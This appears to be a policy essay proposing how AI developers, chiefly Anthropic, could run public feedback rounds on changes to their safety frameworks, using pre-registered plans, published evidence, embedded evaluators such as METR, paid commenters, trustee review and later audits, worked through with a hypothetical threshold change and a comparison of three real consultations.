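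Outsiders can't see whether a question on the list is open. The developer could give them some evidence by writing down, before the round begins, what it would decide if nobody commented. Its trustees or an auditor would hold this note and publish it alongside the final text. Comparing the note with the final decision comes closer to the counterfactual test than comparing the draft with the final text. Staff could cheat by writing down a harsher plan than they really have and then "conceding" the difference, but this is harder if an auditor can check the note against internal messages from the same week.

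The draft should come out while it is still easy to change, before engineers have built safeguards around it. Anyone can check the timing by comparing the publication date with the date the policy takes effect.

The obvious drawback of feedback rounds is delay. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei has defended the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy as necessary for flexibility. Eight-week rounds on all five versions that Anthropic issued this year would have taken 40 weeks. Only substantive changes need a full round, and a week's notice is enough for a corrected definition. But Anthropic once described a real reduction in its security standard as a minor revision, so someone outside management should decide which changes are substantive.

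### Evidence that commenters can use

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Commenters who had only the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from its doubling threshold for automated research than its own staff did.

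Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts, for three reasons. Companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. And everyone could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

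In a feedback round, the developer would publish the tests behind each proposed change, the results, how uncertain they are, and why the results justify the new wording. Some of this could help people build weapons or steal models. The developer could share that part only with a few specialists, who would publish their conclusions and state whether the secret material had affected those conclusions.

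Anthropic already has suitable questions for these specialists. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, an external reviewer of a Risk Report considers how much the company redacted, whether its stated reasons are convincing, whether it fairly balanced the redactions against the public interest, and whether any redaction matters to a point on which the reviewer disagrees. Preparing two versions of the evidence takes staff time, and each extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

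Companies can also use the argument about danger to withhold details that would help a competitor rather than a terrorist. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions to METR's November assessment was that the details would help competitors. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders could ask for a similar table in any feedback round, with a separate reason for each item withheld.

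### Standing access for outside evaluators

Anthropic has gone furthest in sharing secret evidence with outsiders. On September 12, Amodei committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

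METR had started work a month earlier. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

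Anthropic formally announced the arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. These terms are better than those given to Jurkovic and colleagues, whose review Anthropic could have blocked entirely. Still, the November redactions show that METR is much freer to publish its conclusions than its reasons for them.

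Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that others have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible.

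METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November despite its ties to the company. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not require access for embedded evaluators, so the company could end it without changing the policy. A law could require this access, and Amodei has included embedded evaluators in his outline for AI legislation.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a different problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would test its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding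 tool. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Accenture could survive losing the contract, but the team doing the evaluation has a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied.

There are also no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Outsiders could check the terms if Anthropic published its agreements with METR and Accenture, including who can end them and on what grounds.

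Embedded evaluators could help in a feedback round by checking that the published evidence matches the private evidence and seeing whether comments reach the people making the decision. Neither would give the evaluators or the commenters any power over the result.

### Paying people to comment

A security firm can let an employee spend a week on a comment, but a small charity or a junior academic often can't. Paying ten specialists $1,000 a day for five days each would cost a developer $50,000, which is trivial for one that expects to invest a billion dollars in evaluation.

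Deciding who gets the money is harder, because the developer may pick mild critics if it chooses, and people who hope for another grant may keep their comments mild. An independent panel should choose the recipients and pay them regardless of what they write. The developer would publish the recipients' names, the amounts and the selection rules so that outsiders could see whether the money kept going to the same friendly institutions.

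The evidence for paying commenters is only suggestive, because the Spanish councils that paid for facilitators and good information may also have been more willing to listen.

### Replies and someone to enforce them

At two hours per request, one person could write a reasoned response to 60 requests in three weeks. If the company also publishes the comments, anyone can search them for a request and check whether the response left it out.

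Language models make it easy to flood a consultation with thousands of comments that all look different. The developer can use its own models to group them, as long as outsiders can check whether any requests were put in the wrong group. It also helps to ask every commenter which clause they want changed, how and why. Above all, nothing in the round should depend on the number of comments, or campaigners will post copies of the same comment, as they did at Facebook.

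Competitors may comment too, perhaps asking for strict limits that would slow the developer down. Commenters should disclose who employs and funds them, but the developer should answer a rival's argument anyway, since it may be right. (Employees of AI companies may need anonymity. The trustees could hold their names and confirm that they work where they say they do.)

A company can write polished replies to comments without considering them, so a body outside management, such as its trustees, should be able to send the framework back. That body would need narrow grounds, such as an unanswered objection, evidence the company had withheld without good reason, or a substantive change made after comments closed. Like an American judge reviewing an agency's rule, it would not write a better threshold itself. Judges' rulings have sometimes led American agencies to make major changes, but nobody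 knows whether a company's trustees would have a similar effect.

Anthropic's LTBT already has a related power, because it must approve the external reviewers of Risk Reports. The policy excludes reviewers who have a family or romantic relationship, or share a home, with anyone at Anthropic. The same rule applies to their managers. Gyges accuses METR of failing a similar standard, and the LTBT could answer the accusation by publishing how it applied the rule to each reviewer.

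The trustees' power to approve reviewers gives them influence over who assesses Anthropic's risks, but not over what the policy contains. To handle feedback rounds, they would need their own staff and enough time to read the main objections. They should publish every decision, including decisions to let a text through. The company must not be able to abolish their power without their consent. Otherwise it could end that power, as Facebook ended its user votes. Even with these protections, the trustees could fail through inexperience or friendship with executives.

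### Second rounds and audits

If commenters persuade a developer to replace its planned threshold with a new test that outsiders haven't seen, the developer should consult again, for perhaps two weeks and only about the new test. Outsiders can check whether a second consultation was needed by comparing the last draft with the final text.

As in American rulemaking, this feature could lead a developer to refuse a good request just to avoid another round. Keeping the second round short makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

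An audit some months later would check whether the developer had kept its promises. Anthropic's annual third-party review is only a partial precedent, because it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" and the reviewer need not check whether the company carried out the requests it accepted.

An auditor needs only to use the response table to check that accepted changes have reached the people who must apply them, and to compare a sample of the refusals with internal records. Neither task requires deciding whether a threshold is wise. If staff told a commenter that a safeguard was technically impossible but had told the chief executive that it was too expensive, the auditor should report that. Embedded evaluators could do this work, since they already have the access. The main burden on the company is keeping honest records, and readers can check the result only if the auditor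 publishes it.

### An eight-week round on one threshold

Suppose a developer has a threshold for automated research like Anthropic's, which is met when AI progress doubles in speed, and proposes raising it to a tripling. Anthropic's policy illustrates how fast the numbers grow. If improvements in computing power and algorithms normally multiply a company's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 9², or 81, and tripling the pace means multiplying it by 9³, or 729. The proposal would therefore let effective scale grow nine times as much in a year before the threshold applied.

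If this imaginary company crosses the threshold, it must strengthen its security and pause larger training runs until its trustees approve them. Staff estimate that progress is now 1.8 times as fast as normal, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.6, so the company may be about to cross the threshold it wants to move.

A developer deserves the least benefit of the doubt when it loosens a rule in response to a pending event. The blogger thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never risk strict ones, but wants a much higher bar in this situation. The company would therefore keep the old threshold in force during the feedback round and agree not to apply a looser one to any model already in training when the round began.

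| Date (2027) | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The company publishes its open questions and evidence, and leaves a note of its current plan with the trustees | The safety officer writes the list; the trustees confirm that the change is substantive |
| March 8 | Ten specialists receive grants | An independent panel |
| March 15 | Comments on the questions close | |
| March 22 | The company publishes a draft | The chief executive and the safety officer |
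| April 12 | Comments on the draft close | |
| April 19 | The company publishes its response table and revised text | The chief executive and the safety officer |
| April 26 | The trustees pass the text to the board or send it back | The trustees, then the board |

People can comment for five of the eight weeks, which is tight but manageable for one threshold. A complete rewrite would need longer. The company keeps the final decision because the board can still adopt a text that the trustees have sent back twice, but it must publish the trustees' objection beside the new rule.

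One entry in the response table might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Keep the threshold at a doubling |
| Source | 14 individual comments, two from grant holders and one from a competitor's employee; 3,200 similar letters |
| Main argument | A tripling allows 729-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold now |
| Type of change | Substantive |
| Decision | Accepted in part |
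| Reply | Stronger security will still start at a doubling. The pause will start at a tripling, because the present estimate is too uncertain to justify a pause |
| Planned before March 1? | No. The note shows that the company meant to move both duties |
| What would change the answer | An estimate whose whole range is above two |
| Check | The auditor reports by October 26 |

The company has made a real concession, and the note left with the trustees is good evidence that the comments caused it. But the company's reason for refusing the rest is weak, because the estimate could as easily be too low as too high, and uncertainty about a dangerous capability is usually a reason for more caution. If a commenter made this point and the company ignored it, the trustees could send the text back.

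The developer can keep training under the old rule during the eight-week round, so the round has little effect on it unless it crosses the old threshold before April 26. If it does, it has to pause. Executives may object that competitors won't wait, and Karnofsky's argument that the public gains little from one company stopping alone has some force. But the round delays the looser rule by at most eight weeks if the trustees let it through, and a commitment isn't worth much if a company can drop it as soon as it becomes a burden.

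Developers could reduce this problem by consulting on a shared threshold at the same time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed the risks of AI agents inside the companies rather than writing common rules, but the pilot suggests rival developers will sometimes accept the same scrutiny together.

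### Emergency tightening

A developer that discovers a new danger shouldn't have to wait for comments before it responds. The safety officer could immediately lower a threshold or add a safeguard, then tell the trustees within a day and publish the change within a week, leaving out dangerous details. The developer would open a three-week comment period within 14 days of the change and publish its response within 60 days.

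Comments invited after a rule takes effect are easy to ignore, as some American agencies showed, so someone needs to enforce the deadline for the feedback round. If the company missed it, the trustees would run the round themselves. The stricter rule would stay in force in the meantime, because an automatic expiry date would let the company loosen its framework by doing nothing.

Companies could abuse this route by bundling a concession to themselves with a new safeguard, so it should cover only changes that add a duty or make one apply sooner, and the trustees should be able to strike out anything else. Even such changes can do harm. For instance, a new restriction on biology questions might block vaccine researchers, whose comments afterwards could lead the company to make an exception through an ordinary feedback round.

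### How three real rounds score

The table applies the eight features to rounds that AI developers have actually held. "Unknown" means that the public record doesn't settle the question.

| Feature | Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.1 | Microsoft's draft code | OpenAI's Model Spec survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | None published | Unknown | Unknown |
| Draft before adoption | Partly: private previews of 3.0 | Yes | Unknown |
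| Evidence | Partly: a long explanation and a redacted Risk Report | Unknown | Unknown |
| Paid time | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reasoned response | Partly: the changelog leaves out refusals | Not yet | Mostly: a list of accepted, deferred and refused proposals |
| Outside body | No: the board consults the LTBT but can overrule it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fresh round | None recorded | Too early to tell | Unknown |
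| Later audit | Partly: procedure only | Too early to tell | Unknown |

Anthropic's column has the fewest unknowns because the company publishes detailed rules for changing its policy. This makes its gaps easier to see, but doesn't mean it consulted worse than the others. Its round was also the only one on a safety framework, where a developer gives up more by making concessions.

Microsoft did best on timing and OpenAI did best on answering feedback, so the industry already has a working example of each of these two features, at least for behaviour specifications. Microsoft could resolve most of the unknowns about its feedback round by publishing one page alongside the revised code, stating which questions had been open, who made the decisions, and whether anyone outside management could object.
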